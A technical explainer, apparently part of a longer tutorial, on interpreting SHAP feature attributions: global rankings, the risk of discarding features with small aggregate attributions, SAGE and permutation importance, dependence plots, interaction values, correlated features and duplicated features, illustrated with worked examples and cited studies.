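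In the income model, capital gain ranked third by mean absolute value, at 0.73, even though it was among the top three features for only 20 per cent of people. Hours worked per week had a mean absolute value of 0.43 but was in the top three for 34 per cent. Capital loss ranked eighth by mean absolute value and second by range, because a few people had extremely high losses.

In the mortality model, the attributions for red and white blood cell counts both had a large range, but only white cell count also ranked highly by typical range. White cell count therefore strongly influenced the predictions for a sizeable group of people, while the large range for red cell count may have come from a few outliers.

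Okeson and colleagues also interviewed ten developers experienced with explanation tools. All ten used rankings by mean absolute value in their work, and some already knew that these rankings can miss rare but influential features. Seven of them returned for a second study. They first saw the usual ranking alongside plots of the individual attributions, and described what the model had learned and how they would debug it. They then did the same with all four rankings in view.

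Five of the seven participants looked for features whose positions differed between the rankings and tried to find out why. One traced the high rank of capital gain to outliers. Another noticed diastolic blood pressures below 20, which are almost certainly errors or missing values. Participants generally became less sure that they understood the model, as the researchers had hoped, but they worried about the time needed to compare four rankings.

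The examples from the two models are stronger evidence than the interviews. Every participant saw the single ranking first, so some of their later doubts may have come from spending longer with the model. Okeson and colleagues also did not score participants' answers, and someone can become less confident without becoming more accurate. Still, the earlier plots already contained the distributions behind the new rankings, and participants had not acted on them.

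### Dropping a feature with a small aggregate attribution

A feature whose mean absolute attribution is close to zero may not be safe to remove, because a small attribution can be the sum of two large opposing effects. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the model x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the attribution of x₁ is 0 whenever x₂ = −1, because the effect of x₁ alone and its half of the interaction cancel. Yet changing x₁ from −1 to 1 in those cases lowers the prediction from 0 to −2.

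In that model, x₁ still has sizeable attributions in the cases with x₂ = 1. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that the cancellation can extend to every case in the data. In its main example, the values of two features lie on a ring when plotted against each other. The model's output on the ring clearly depends on the first feature, but that feature's interventional SHAP value is zero at every point of the ring.

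They found the example with a linear program, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints. This method applies because each SHAP value is a weighted sum of the model's outputs, so requiring it to be zero gives a linear equation. They divided the plane into a grid and used the program to choose an output for each square, keeping the first feature's attributions at zero on the ring while maximising the difference between the outputs at two points with the same value of the second feature.

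You can check a smaller example, with features p and q, by hand. The model returns p when q = 0 and −3p otherwise. The data consist of four equally common cases.

| p | q | Prediction | Attribution of p | Attribution of q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The prediction equals p in every case, but SHAP attributes all of it to q. In the case p = 1, q = 0, SHAP starts from the average prediction of 0. If it reveals p first, it fills in q from its overall distribution. Half the time q is 0 and the model returns 1, and half the time q is 1 or −1 and the model returns −3, so the expected prediction falls to −1. If SHAP reveals p after q, the expected prediction rises from 0 to 1. The two changes average zero, so p's attribution is zero.

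The −3 comes from combinations such as p = 1, q = 1, which never occur in the data. Conditional SHAP would avoid them and give +1 to p and 0 to q. Bhattacharjee and colleagues study only interventional SHAP because it is more common in practice.

Both examples were built to deceive, so they don't show how often a feature is hidden this way in an ordinary trained model. But it could happen, because training usually does little to control a model's output on combinations absent from the data.

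### The theorem and the remedy

Bhattacharjee and colleagues include the missing combinations in the average. They define an extended distribution in which each feature keeps its own distribution but is independent of all the others. For p and q, this covers all nine combinations of −1, 0 and 1. They prove that a feature's SHAP value is zero throughout the extended distribution if and only if the model's output never depends on that feature there. The extended distribution includes the real cases, so the feature is then irrelevant to them too.

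In the proof, the SHAP value is a difference, A − B. A is a weighted average of the expected predictions for sets of known features that include the feature, and B is the corresponding average for sets that exclude it. B cannot depend on the feature. If the attribution is always zero, A equals B, so A cannot depend on the feature either. The hard part is showing that A would depend on the feature if the model did.

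In practice, an analyst can sample from the extended distribution by shuffling the data:

1. Randomly permute each column of feature values separately, which breaks the links between features.
2. Calculate SHAP values for the shuffled rows, using the shuffled data as the background.
3. Average the absolute values for each feature.

For a large dataset made up of the four cases above, this raises the aggregate attribution of p from 0 to about 0.5, the same as that of q.

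Real attributions are rarely exactly zero, so a further theorem covers small ones. Suppose the model's output is between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's mean absolute SHAP value is at most ε when both the rows and the background come from the extended distribution. Then some function that ignores the feature approximates the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. A similar result holds for KernelSHAP, a popular algorithm for approximating SHAP values, even if its approximation is inaccurate, but the bound has an extra term for the error from using a finite sample.

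The guarantee is weak unless ε is very small. With ten features, d² is 100. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives a mean squared error of at most 0.25, so the theorem is informative only when ε is below 0.0025. Guaranteeing a typical error of 0.1 or less requires an ε of at most 0.0001.

The error is also averaged over the extended distribution, not just over real cases. When features are strongly correlated, most shuffled rows may be unrealistic. If real cases made up only 1 per cent of the extended distribution, the mean squared error could be 0.01 even with an error of 1 on every real case.

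The theorem applies to one feature at a time, so errors can build up when an analyst removes twenty. It also doesn't imply that a feature with a large attribution is necessary. If a model uses one of two identical columns, that column can get a large attribution even though a new model could use the other equally well. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say that better methods exist for eliminating features, and that their result is meant for settings where people already use SHAP.

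A review of recent scientific papers suggests that researchers are cautious about discarding features outright. Most use mean absolute SHAP values to choose which features to study more closely, such as the top 4 of 32 in a model of wastewater treatment. The other 28 don't get a closer look, including any that this method ranks too low.

### Measures based on loss of accuracy

*A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference* (2024) notes that aggregated SHAP values are calculated from the model's predictions without using the true outcomes, so the rankings by SHAP value above don't depend on whether the predictions are right. Other measures quantify how much a feature contributes to accuracy.

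Permutation importance, the simplest measure, is the increase in the model's error on held-out data when one feature's values are shuffled. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) repeats the shuffle 30 times for each feature to estimate the uncertainty, and reports the results alongside SHAP values because the two measure different things.

*Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) introduced SAGE, which applies the Shapley formula to accuracy. The value of a set of features is how much knowing them reduces the model's average error, compared with predicting the mean for everyone. A feature's SAGE value is its average marginal contribution to that reduction. SAGE values add up to the model's total improvement over the mean prediction, and a feature that makes predictions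 worse can get a negative value.

The original model, f = 2.2a + 4bc, shows how far these measures can differ from SHAP. The results below measure accuracy by squared error in two cases. In the first, the true outcomes equal the predictions. In the second, they equal 1.1 + 4bc, so using a makes the model less accurate.

| True outcome | Feature | Mean absolute SHAP | Permutation importance | SAGE |
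|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2a + 4bc | a | 1.1 | 2.42 | 1.21 |
| 2.2a + 4bc | b | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.50 |
| 1.1 + 4bc | a | 1.1 | 0 | −1.21 |
| 1.1 + 4bc | b | 1.0 | 4.00 | 1.50 |

The SHAP column is the same for both outcomes because the model is the same. When the model is wrong to use *a*, shuffling *a* produces different errors of the same size, so the permutation importance of *a* is 0. SAGE compares using *a* with averaging over it, which would remove those errors, so the SAGE value of *a* is negative. The SHAP column shows what drives the model's predictions, while the other columns show which features help it predict correctly.

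Covert and colleagues used SAGE to find faulty data given to a bank marketing model. When they shifted the month by one in a test set, the SAGE value for month fell well below its usual level. Mean absolute SHAP values are not designed to detect such errors, since a model can rely just as heavily on a corrupted feature.

They also tested whether importance scores predict how well a model performs with only some of the features. For five datasets, they retrained models on thousands of feature subsets and correlated each model's performance with the total importance of its features. SAGE was the best or close to the best on every dataset, but its lead over permutation importance was small. On the bank data, for example, the correlations were 0.994 for SAGE and 0.992 for permutation importance. They did not include mean absolute SHAP in this comparison.

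Wallsberger, Knauer and Matzka (2024), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Beyond Feature Attributions*, compared SAGE with mean absolute SHAP on synthetic data in which they knew the six relevant features. For each of 100 random resamples of the data, they checked whether the six highest-ranked features were the right ones. With 200 examples of the rarer class per feature, SAGE usually found the correct set and mean absolute SHAP rarely did. With 100 per feature, all the methods almost always failed. Shapley effects, which apply the Shapley formula to the model's output rather than its accuracy, did about as well as SAGE, so the advantage over mean absolute SHAP can't be due only to the use of true outcomes. The comparison covers one type of model and one way of generating data, so its results may not hold more widely.

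Correlated features also cause problems for measures of accuracy. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) shows that shuffling one of several related features can give misleading results because it tests the model on unrealistic combinations of values. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) adds that the model's error can rise sharply even when the shuffled feature is nearly redundant.

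The example with p and q shows how serious this can be. If the true outcome is p, the model makes no errors on real cases, and predicting 0 for everyone would give a mean squared error of 0.5. Shuffling p raises the error to 3, and shuffling q raises it to 4, although p alone determines the outcome. SAGE, as Covert and colleagues define it, uses conditional distributions and correctly gives 0.5 to p and 0 to q. But their practical algorithm fills in missing features from those features' overall distributions, so for this model it would give −0.5 to p and 1.0 to q.

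Sarpong and Commey caution that using any global Shapley score to select features is a separate modelling decision, and cite counterexamples in which such scores choose poor subsets. A more direct test is to train a new model without the feature and compare the two models' accuracy on held-out data. But Covert and colleagues point out that two perfectly correlated features will both look unimportant in this test, because a model can use either one in place of the other. After removing one, an analyst should therefore repeat the test before removing the second.

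## Relating a feature's values to its attributions

In the model f = 2.2a + 4bc, feature b has a mean absolute attribution of 1.0, but an analyst can't tell from that number whether high values of b raise or lower the prediction. To find out, the analyst has to compare b's values with its attributions, usually in a chart. People tend to interpret the trend as the effect of changing the feature, which is correct only for some models.

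### Dependence plots and beeswarm plots

A dependence plot covers one feature and has a dot for each row of the attribution table. The horizontal axis is the feature's value and the vertical axis is its attribution. For the eight-row table, the plot of a has dots at −1.1 where a = 0 and at +1.1 where a = 1. The plot of b has dots at −1.5 and −0.5 where b = 0, and at +0.5 and +1.5 where b = 1. Dots at the same height can have different predictions. When b = 0 and c = 1, for example, the model returns 0 or 2.2 depending on a, but b's attribution is −1.5 either way.

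A beeswarm plot shows all the features at once. Lundberg and colleagues introduced it, under the name "summary plot", to replace bar charts of importance. Each feature has a row, and each case has one dot in every row. A dot's horizontal position shows the attribution, and its colour shows the feature's value, from blue for low to red for high. Dots that would overlap pile up, so a tall pile means that many cases have similar attributions. In Lundberg and colleagues' model of mortality, the rows tend to have long tails to the right but not to the left, which means that extreme measurements can raise the predicted risk a lot but cannot lower it much.

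If a row changes smoothly from blue on the left to red on the right, the attribution rises with the feature's value. If the relation is U-shaped, blue and red dots mix at the right end, and the purple dots for middle values lie on the left.

A beeswarm plot doesn't show which dots in different rows belong to the same case. In the example, b's red dots lie at both +0.5 and +1.5, but the chart doesn't show that c accounts for the difference. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) adds that the dots for a small but clinically important group can disappear among those of the majority. It recommends a waterfall plot, which breaks down a single prediction, for explaining one patient's risk.

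### Additive features

A dependence plot is easiest to interpret when the feature enters the model additively. The model is then the sum of a term g that depends only on this feature and a term h that depends only on the others:

f(x) = g(xᵢ) + h(x_R)

Interventional SHAP has a simple form in this case. Take any set S of known features that leaves out i. Learning the value of i replaces the average of g with g(xᵢ) and doesn't change the expected value of h, so the marginal contribution is g(xᵢ) minus the average of g. That is the same for every S, and an average of equal numbers is the number itself:

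φᵢ = g(xᵢ) − E( g(Xᵢ) )

The attribution is the feature's own term minus the mean of that term. This holds even when the features are dependent, because interventional SHAP fills in the remaining values without conditioning on the known ones.

An older way to chart the effect of a feature is the partial dependence plot. For each value z on a grid, the analyst sets the feature to z in every background case, runs the model and averages the predictions. The result is PDᵢ(z) = E( f(z, X_R) ), which for an additive feature equals g(z) plus the mean of h. Since the means of g and h add up to the average prediction,

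φᵢ = PDᵢ(xᵢ) − average prediction

and the dots of the dependence plot lie on the partial dependence curve, shifted vertically by a constant. For a in the example, the partial dependence is 1.0 at a = 0 and 3.2 at a = 1. Subtracting the average prediction of 2.1 gives −1.1 and +1.1, as in the table.

*SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model* (Mayer, 2022) proves this result for boosted trees, a common type of model that adds up many small decision trees. Mayer illustrates it with synthetic data on 82,017 workers' compensation claims. In his first model, each tree could use only one feature, which rules out interactions, and the dependence plots ran parallel to the partial dependence curves. The model predicts the logarithm of the expected claim. With everything else fixed, being female raised this by 0.32, which makes the expected claim about 38 per cent larger. His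 second model allowed interactions except with the accident date and the worker's sex. The plots for those two features stayed parallel to their curves, while the others showed vertical scatter. An analyst can therefore rely on the plot of an additive feature even if the rest of the model is complicated.

To check a whole model, *InstaSHAP* suggests training an additive model on the same data. If the additive model is as accurate as the original or can easily reproduce its predictions, *InstaSHAP* considers SHAP values generally trustworthy for that dataset. Reproducing the predictions is the stricter test, since two equally accurate models can respond differently to the same feature. Additive models, sometimes with a few two-feature terms, often do well on tabular data, but they fell far short in an experiment on classifying birds in photographs.

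### Switching b from 0 to 1

The effect of feature b depends on c, so b is not additive. Its values and attributions still have a correlation of 0.89, and every attribution at b = 1 is higher than every attribution at b = 0. An analyst might conclude that raising b raises the prediction. The table shows how the prediction changes when b goes from 0 to 1 and the other features stay the same.

| Value of c | Change in b's attribution | Change in c's attribution | Change in prediction |
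|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1 | +3 | +1 | +4 |

Completeness requires the changes in the attributions to add up to the change in the prediction. A dependence plot of b shows only the change in b's attribution, and the rest is in the plot of c. The plot of b overstates the effect of switching b when c = 0 and understates it when c = 1.

Averaged over both values of c, the attribution of b correctly rises by 2, as do the prediction and the partial dependence curve of b. But the prediction does not change by 2 in any single case. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve traces the prediction for one case as a feature varies. The ICE curves for b are flat in the cases with c = 0 and rise by 4 in the others.

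The trend in a dependence plot can have the opposite sign to the feature's effect on the prediction. *Fast Estimation of Partial Dependence Functions using Trees* (Liu, Steensgaard and colleagues, 2025) uses the model x₁ + 2x₁x₂ to show that a SHAP value includes only half of a two-way interaction. If the features are independent and average zero, the attribution of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. If x₂ is also spread evenly between −1 and 1, this attribution rises with x₁ whatever the value of x₂, so the dots for every level of x₂ slope upward. But the prediction changes by 1 + 2x₂ for each unit of x₁, which is negative when x₂ is below −0.5, a quarter of the time.

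### Main effects and interaction values

Lundberg and colleagues proposed SHAP interaction values to separate what a feature contributes alone from what it contributes jointly with another. For features i and j the interaction value is

Φᵢⱼ = Σ ( |S|! (n − |S| − 2)! / (2(n − 1)!) ) × ( v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S ∪ {j}) + v(S) )

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out both features. The second bracket measures how much more the two features change the expected prediction together than they do separately. The 2 in the denominator gives half of the interaction to each feature. The main effect of i is its SHAP value minus all its interaction values.

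For the case a = 1, b = 1, c = 0, the possible sets S are the empty set and {a}, each with weight 1/4. The expected predictions from the start of the worked example give 1.1 − 3.1 − 1.1 + 2.1 = −1.0 for the empty set, and 2.2 − 4.2 − 2.2 + 3.2 = −1.0 for {a}. The interaction value of b and c is therefore −0.5. Since b doesn't interact with a, its main effect is 0.5 − (−0.5) = +1.0.

| b | c | Attribution of b | Main effect of b | Interaction value with c |
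|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +0.5 |

With this split, an analyst can recover the true effect of switching b by adding both features' halves of the interaction to the main effect. When c = 0, the main effect rises by 2 and the full interaction falls by 2, so the prediction stays the same. When c = 1, both rise by 2, so the prediction rises by 4.

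*Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) compares interaction values with joint partial dependence, which fixes two features and averages over the rest. Joint partial dependence includes the main effects as well as the interaction, so it shows the combined response directly. For b and c, it is 5.1 when both are 1 and 1.1 otherwise. The interaction values are +0.5 when b and c are equal and −0.5 when they differ. They isolate the interaction but don't resemble the model's response.

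Each interaction value describes a pair of features, and a model with 14 features has 91 pairs. Interaction values also don't separate interactions among three or more features. A feature's SHAP value includes a third of each three-way interaction involving that feature and a quarter of each four-way one.

### Scatter, colour and regions

In the plot of b, dots with the same value of b are 1.0 apart vertically. With exact interventional SHAP, such scatter is evidence of an interaction. Colouring the dots by a second feature can show which feature interacts with b. If they are coloured by c, the dots with c = 1 are the lower ones at b = 0 and the upper ones at b = 1.

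Lundberg and colleagues used colour this way for systolic blood pressure in the mortality model. High blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for young people than for old. When they plotted the main effect alone, very little scatter remained. Most of the scatter they had removed came from the interaction with age.

*Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, which models unwanted background light in a camera on the Hubble Space Telescope, instead treats large scatter as a sign that the model hasn't learned a relation reliably, and draws a band around the middle 90 per cent or so of the attributions. That can be a sensible warning, because a model trained on sparse data may learn spurious interactions, and approximate SHAP algorithms add noise. But scatter alone doesn't show that a relation is unreliable, since the attributions of b are scattered even though the model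 is an exact formula.

Colour becomes hard to interpret when several features interact. Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2023), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, propose an algorithm called GADGET that divides the data into regions with less interaction. For dependence plots it works as follows:

1. Fit a smooth curve to the attributions of each feature of interest, and add up the squared distances between the dots and the curves.
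2. Try dividing the cases in two at each threshold of each candidate feature, and repeat step 1 in both parts.
3. Keep the division with the smallest total distance, and continue within each part until further divisions gain little.

They tested GADGET on simulated data in which the outcome was x₃ + 3x₁ when x₃ was positive and x₃ − 3x₁ otherwise. For a neural network trained on 500 cases, the partial dependence curve of x₁ was almost flat, as if x₁ had no influence. GADGET split the data near x₃ = 0. In the version based on partial dependence, this split removed about 98 per cent of the variation due to interactions, and the slopes for x₁ in the two regions were about +3 and −3.

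The dependence plots also separated into two regions, but their slopes were only half as steep because SHAP assigned the other half of the interaction to x₃. Recalculating the SHAP values in each region, with only that region's cases as the background, restores the full slopes. Likewise, b's attributions are −2 and +2 when the background contains only the c = 1 cases, so they differ by the full 4. An analyst studying how the model responds within a subgroup should therefore restrict both the background and the rows being explained to that subgroup.

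Too many regions leave the analyst with too many plots, and some may reflect chance. Herbinger and colleagues therefore test which features to include. They shuffle the outcomes, retrain the model and measure how much variation appears when there is nothing real to learn. They count a feature as interacting only if its variation in the original model clearly exceeds this level.

### Correlated features

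Dependence plots mean something different under conditional SHAP, which also credits a feature for what its value implies about the others. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (Michiels, De Vos and Suykens, 2023) uses the same model as Janzing and colleagues, which returns its first feature and ignores its second. In this version, however, the two features agree only 70 per cent of the time.

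Suppose both features are 1. If conditional SHAP reveals the second feature first, the expected prediction rises from 0.5 to 0.7. If it reveals the second feature last, the prediction doesn't change. The second feature therefore gets +0.1, the average of these two changes, and by the same reasoning it gets −0.1 whenever it is 0. Its dependence plot has no scatter and a correlation of 1, although the model never uses it. The first feature gets +0.4 when both features are 1 and +0.6 when only the first is 1, so its plot has scatter even though the model contains no interaction.

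Michiels and colleagues argue that both kinds of information can be useful. A defendant whose features are a prior offence and race wants to know whether the model uses race directly. A patient whose features are a high heart rate and obesity may want to know that losing weight could lower the heart rate and so the predicted risk, though whether it would is a causal question that can't be answered from the attributions. Michiels and colleagues therefore split each conditional SHAP value into an interventional part, due to the feature's own role in the model, and a dependent part, due to what the feature implies about features not yet revealed. In the example, the second feature's +0.1 belongs entirely to the dependent part.

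The two parts of a feature's attribution can follow opposite trends as the feature's value increases. Michiels and colleagues trained a model to predict forest fires in Algeria from four weather measurements, then calculated the rank correlation between each measurement and each part of its attribution.

| Measurement | Correlation with interventional part | Correlation with dependent part |
|---|---|---|
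| Wind speed | 0.86 | 0.41 |
| Relative humidity | −0.69 | −0.29 |
| Temperature | 0.79 | −0.52 |
| Rain | −0.88 | 0.75 |

More rain directly lowered the predicted risk, but the dependent part of rain's attribution rose with rain. The paper explains this by rain's association with temperature and wind once the other variables are held fixed. Anyone claiming that "the attribution of rain falls as rain increases" would need to specify which part they mean.

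*How important are the genes to explain the outcome* (2026) found a similar shift in a simulation. Interventional attributions reproduced the relationships in the underlying regression, while conditional ones added indirect effects. With conditional attributions, one feature's share of the variation in the outcome rose from 0.11 to 0.25. Most of that increase came from a correlated feature, whose share fell from 0.66 to 0.50.

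With some software, the shape of a tree model's dependence plot may also partly reflect how the trees were built. The "path-dependent" version of the SHAP algorithm, which XGBoost and LightGBM use, estimates missing features from the number of training cases in each branch of a tree. Liu and colleagues prove that when features are correlated, this algorithm can give different attributions to two trees with identical predictions. More data doesn't necessarily remove the error.

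### Explanation Cards

An analyst with access to the model can test directly whether a dependence plot reflects the change in prediction. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) proposes that anyone who provides an explanation include such a test and state plainly what users can conclude from it.

Their main example is a doctor using a model that predicts heart disease. For a patient aged 43, age has an attribution of −0.22. In a dependence plot, most patients around that age have attributions between −0.3 and −0.1, and the attributions are close to zero at 53. The doctor might conclude that similar patients have similar attributions, that this patient's predicted risk would be higher at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age in general. The plot is good evidence for the first conclusion. The other two are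 about predictions, and they hold only if the model is at least roughly additive.

Günther and colleagues show that even the first can fail. In a random forest, another type of tree model, they looked at one patient's 50 nearest neighbours in the data. Some had positive attributions for age and others had negative ones, even when they were almost the same age. In a boosted-tree model, age attributions rose with age among a different patient and that patient's neighbours. But when the researchers raised that patient's age and kept the other inputs fixed, the predicted risk fell. The rest of the change must have been in the attributions of other features. The researchers suggest exercise-induced angina, whose attribution ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the patients who had it.

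To make a card, the provider follows these steps for each feature:

1. Find the 50 cases most similar to the one being explained, and record the range of every feature among them. These ranges define a local region.
2. Plot the attributions of the 50 cases against the feature's values, and fit a curve.
3. For each case, vary the feature across its range while keeping the others fixed, and record the predictions. Shift the resulting ICE curve up or down so that it passes through the case's dot.
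4. Draw dotted lines along the highest and lowest of the shifted curves.

If the dotted lines are close together, the dependence plot approximates how the prediction changes for everyone in the region. One published card is for a man whom the model classifies as sick. His region covers men aged 29 to 62 with a resting blood pressure of 112 to 160, among other limits. The lines for age are close together, and according to the card, the attributions "roughly reflect how age affects the prediction". For the patient whose predicted risk fell with age, the lines are far apart, a sign that the doctor should not use the plot this way.

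The same construction works for the eight-row table. For a, all the shifted curves coincide, so there is no gap. For b, the lines are flat when c = 0 and rise by 4 when c = 1. The dotted lines range from −2.5 to +0.5 at b = 0 and from −0.5 to +2.5 at b = 1, so the gap is 3 at each end, which is larger than the average rise of 2 in the attributions.

The dotted lines can also reveal an interaction that causes no scatter. Suppose b and c always have the same value. Interventional SHAP gives b an attribution of −1 when both are 0 and +1 when both are 1, so the plot is a perfect line that rises by 2. But raising b alone from 0 doesn't change the prediction, and lowering it alone from 1 reduces the prediction by 4. The dotted lines are 2 apart at both ends. This test relies on combinations that never occur in the data, so someone who cares only about realistic cases may not mind if a plot fails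 it.

Günther and colleagues also use the scatter in a model's attributions to bound its distance from an additive model. Suppose that, within a region, the variance left in each feature's attributions after accounting for the feature's own value is at most ε on average. If there are d features, some additive model then approximates the original with a mean squared error of at most d²ε in that region. The condition applies to every feature, so low scatter in one feature's plot isn't enough. The bound also covers only cases that occur in the region. When b and c are always equal, an additive model fits the data perfectly, but the theorem doesn't cover what happens if one changes without the other.

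The cards have practical limits. The dotted lines follow the most extreme of 50 curves, so one unusual patient can widen the gap even if the plot is accurate for the other 49. The method also needs access to the model, and the card is fairly technical. Günther and colleagues leave the question of whether the cards reduce misinterpretation to future studies.

### Correlations, trends and thresholds

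A correlation coefficient is suitable when the dots lie roughly along a straight line and the question is how closely they follow it. It doesn't measure the size of the effect. The correlation for a is 1, and would still be 1 if the coefficient of a were 0.01 instead of 2.2. A slope or a difference is better for describing size, as in "the mean attribution of b is 2.0 higher at b = 1 than at b = 0".

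If the attributions rise steadily but not in a straight line, a claim about a monotone trend fits better. Rank correlations such as Kendall's tau can measure this trend. Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of cases are in the same order by feature value and by attribution with how many are in opposite orders. The claim should specify whether it is about the average attribution at each value or about every case. For a guarantee about predictions, Mayer notes that most boosted-tree software can force the model's response to a feature to be monotone during training.

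Neither measure works for a U-shaped relation, because the fall and the rise can cancel out. The Hubble analysis orders the rows of its beeswarm plots by Kendall's tau, so that the tightest relations come first. But for one of the camera's filters, the predicted background is high when the Earth's magnetic field is either strong or weak. A relation like that can end up near the bottom of the plot even if it is large and regular. An analyst should describe it in two parts, one on each side of the minimum.

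A threshold best describes the relationship when attributions change abruptly. In *Using 23 Years of ACS/SBC Data to Understand Backgrounds*, the attribution of the Sun's altitude jumps at 0° for several filters, and the predicted background increases by 2 to 20 times its median when the Sun is high. The model had no information that 0° is the horizon, so the match with physics is good evidence that it learned something real. For another filter, the attribution of the camera's temperature rises sharply at about 24 °C.

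For an additive feature, jumps like these stay in the same place whichever background the analyst chooses, but the point where attributions change from negative to positive moves with the background. That point is where the feature's term equals its mean over the background. In the earlier example of ten patients, it is their average blood pressure of 86.

*Complex Scalar Singlet Model* (2025), a particle physics study, trained a classifier to predict which parameter values produce a strong phase transition in the early universe. For one ratio of parameters, it found positive attributions only when the ratio was between about 2.5 and 3. This range agreed with direct numerical scans of the physical model, which don't depend on a SHAP background.

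## Comparing features with one another

You can compare the importance of features a and b for one prediction, across a whole dataset, or only in the cases that meet some condition. In the model f = 2.2a + 4bc, a has a slightly larger mean absolute attribution than b over all eight cases (1.1 against 1.0), but b ranks well above a when c = 1 (at 1.5) and well below it when c = 0 (at 0.5). No single prediction gives b an attribution of size 1.0, and the near-tie in the global ranking appears only because the mean combines these two halves of the dataset.

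A global ranking can therefore change when the mix of cases changes. If a share p of the rows have c = 1 and the background stays the same, the mean absolute attribution of b is 0.5 + p, so b overtakes a once p is above 0.6. A hospital could see two features swap places only because it began to treat more patients of one kind. It helps to report, alongside the means, how often one feature outranks the other, which here is in 50 per cent of cases.

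Within one prediction, the sign of an attribution matters as well as its size. When a = 1, b = 1 and c = 0, the attributions are +1.1, +0.5 and −1.5. Feature c has the largest attribution in magnitude, but it lowers the prediction, and feature a raises it the most.

### Duplicated features

Rankings also depend on how the data divide information into columns. Suppose someone adds a column a′ that is an exact copy of a, and the model's predictions stay the same. Conditional SHAP divides the credit equally, so each column gets half of a's original attribution. The mean absolute attribution of a falls from 1.10 to 0.55, which moves a from first place to joint last, behind b and c at 1.0 each.

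Under interventional SHAP, the result depends on the model's formula. If the model still computes 2.2a, then a still gets 1.10 and the copy, a′, gets 0. If it computes 1.1a + 1.1a′, which gives the same prediction in every real case, each gets 0.55.

Copying a doesn't affect the attributions of b and c, because a doesn't interact with them. But Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that a copy can change the attributions of other features as well. For b, a copy b′ and the feature c, their formulas for conditional SHAP are:

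- attribution of c = 1/3 × (contribution of c alone) + 2/3 × (contribution of c after b)
- attribution of b = 1/3 × (contribution of b alone) + 1/6 × (contribution of b after c)

All four weights would be 1/2 without the copy. Adding it makes c more likely to come after b or b′ in a random order, and b then contributes only when it comes before b′.

When a, b and c are all 1, whichever of b and c comes first contributes 1 by raising the expected value of 4bc from 1 to 2, and the other contributes 2 by raising it from 2 to 4.

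| | a | b | Copy of b | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the copy | 1.10 | 1.50 | – | 1.50 |
| With the copy | 1.10 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.67 |

Feature b drops from joint first place to below a. Together, b and its copy get 1.33, less than the 1.50 that b had by itself. Kumar and colleagues point out that if a sensitive feature is perfectly correlated with a non-sensitive one, fairness audits of effectively the same model will give different results depending on whether they count the non-sensitive one as a feature.

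Some other importance measures are less affected. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (2020) proposes scoring each feature by its largest marginal contribution to any set of features, rather than its average contribution. Adding a copy of a feature can lower its average contribution but not its largest. When the researchers added three copies of the top-ranked feature, the top of the ranking stayed the same and the lower ranks changed slightly.

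Partly redundant features share credit in a similar way. *MinShap* (2026) gives the example of a chain in which each feature equals the previous one plus random noise, and the outcome equals the third feature plus noise. Once the third feature is known, the other two add no information about the outcome. If the value of a set of features is the variance it explains, the Shapley values are still 0.33, 0.83 and 1.83. The third feature correctly ranks first, but the positive values for the others don't mean that a prediction needs them.

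### Grouping and splitting

An analyst can avoid the effect of copies by treating related columns as one feature. *groupShapley* (Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas, 2021) applies the Shapley formula to groups instead of single features, so all the features in a group become known at the same moment. If b and its copy form a group, the group and c each get 1.50, the same as b and c would get without the copy. Adding up the separate attributions of b and its copy would give only 1.33. Jullum and colleagues prove that grouping features and adding up their separate attributions give the same result if the groups are independent of one another and the model is a sum of separate terms, one for each group.

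Features can be grouped by meaning, such as everything about a house's location, or by statistical dependence, but there is no gold standard for grouping them. The choice can determine the ranking, because a group of ten features may outrank a feature that ranks above each of the ten individually. A global ranking also depends on whether the attributions are added before or after taking absolute values. In the original example, b and c each have a mean absolute attribution of 1.0, so adding them after taking absolute values gives 2.0. Adding them first gives a combined attribution of −1 in three quarters of cases and +3 in the rest, so the mean absolute value is 1.5.

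Many models split a categorical feature, such as race, into a separate yes-or-no column for each category. An applicant may then get one attribution for being White and another for not being Black, and neither measures the effect of race as a whole. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) added up these attributions to get a total for race, but found that even this total could fall to nearly zero when they merged two categories, such as White and Black.

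Hwang and colleagues found that sorting ages into bins can change the attribution for age, even when the classifier stays the same. For one person in a US census dataset, age had the largest attribution, at 0.99. After they divided ages into 12 equal ranges and replaced each age with the median of its range, the attribution fell to 0.37 and age ranked fifth. In some cases age moved by as many as 20 places. They warn that a company could use such changes to hide discrimination.

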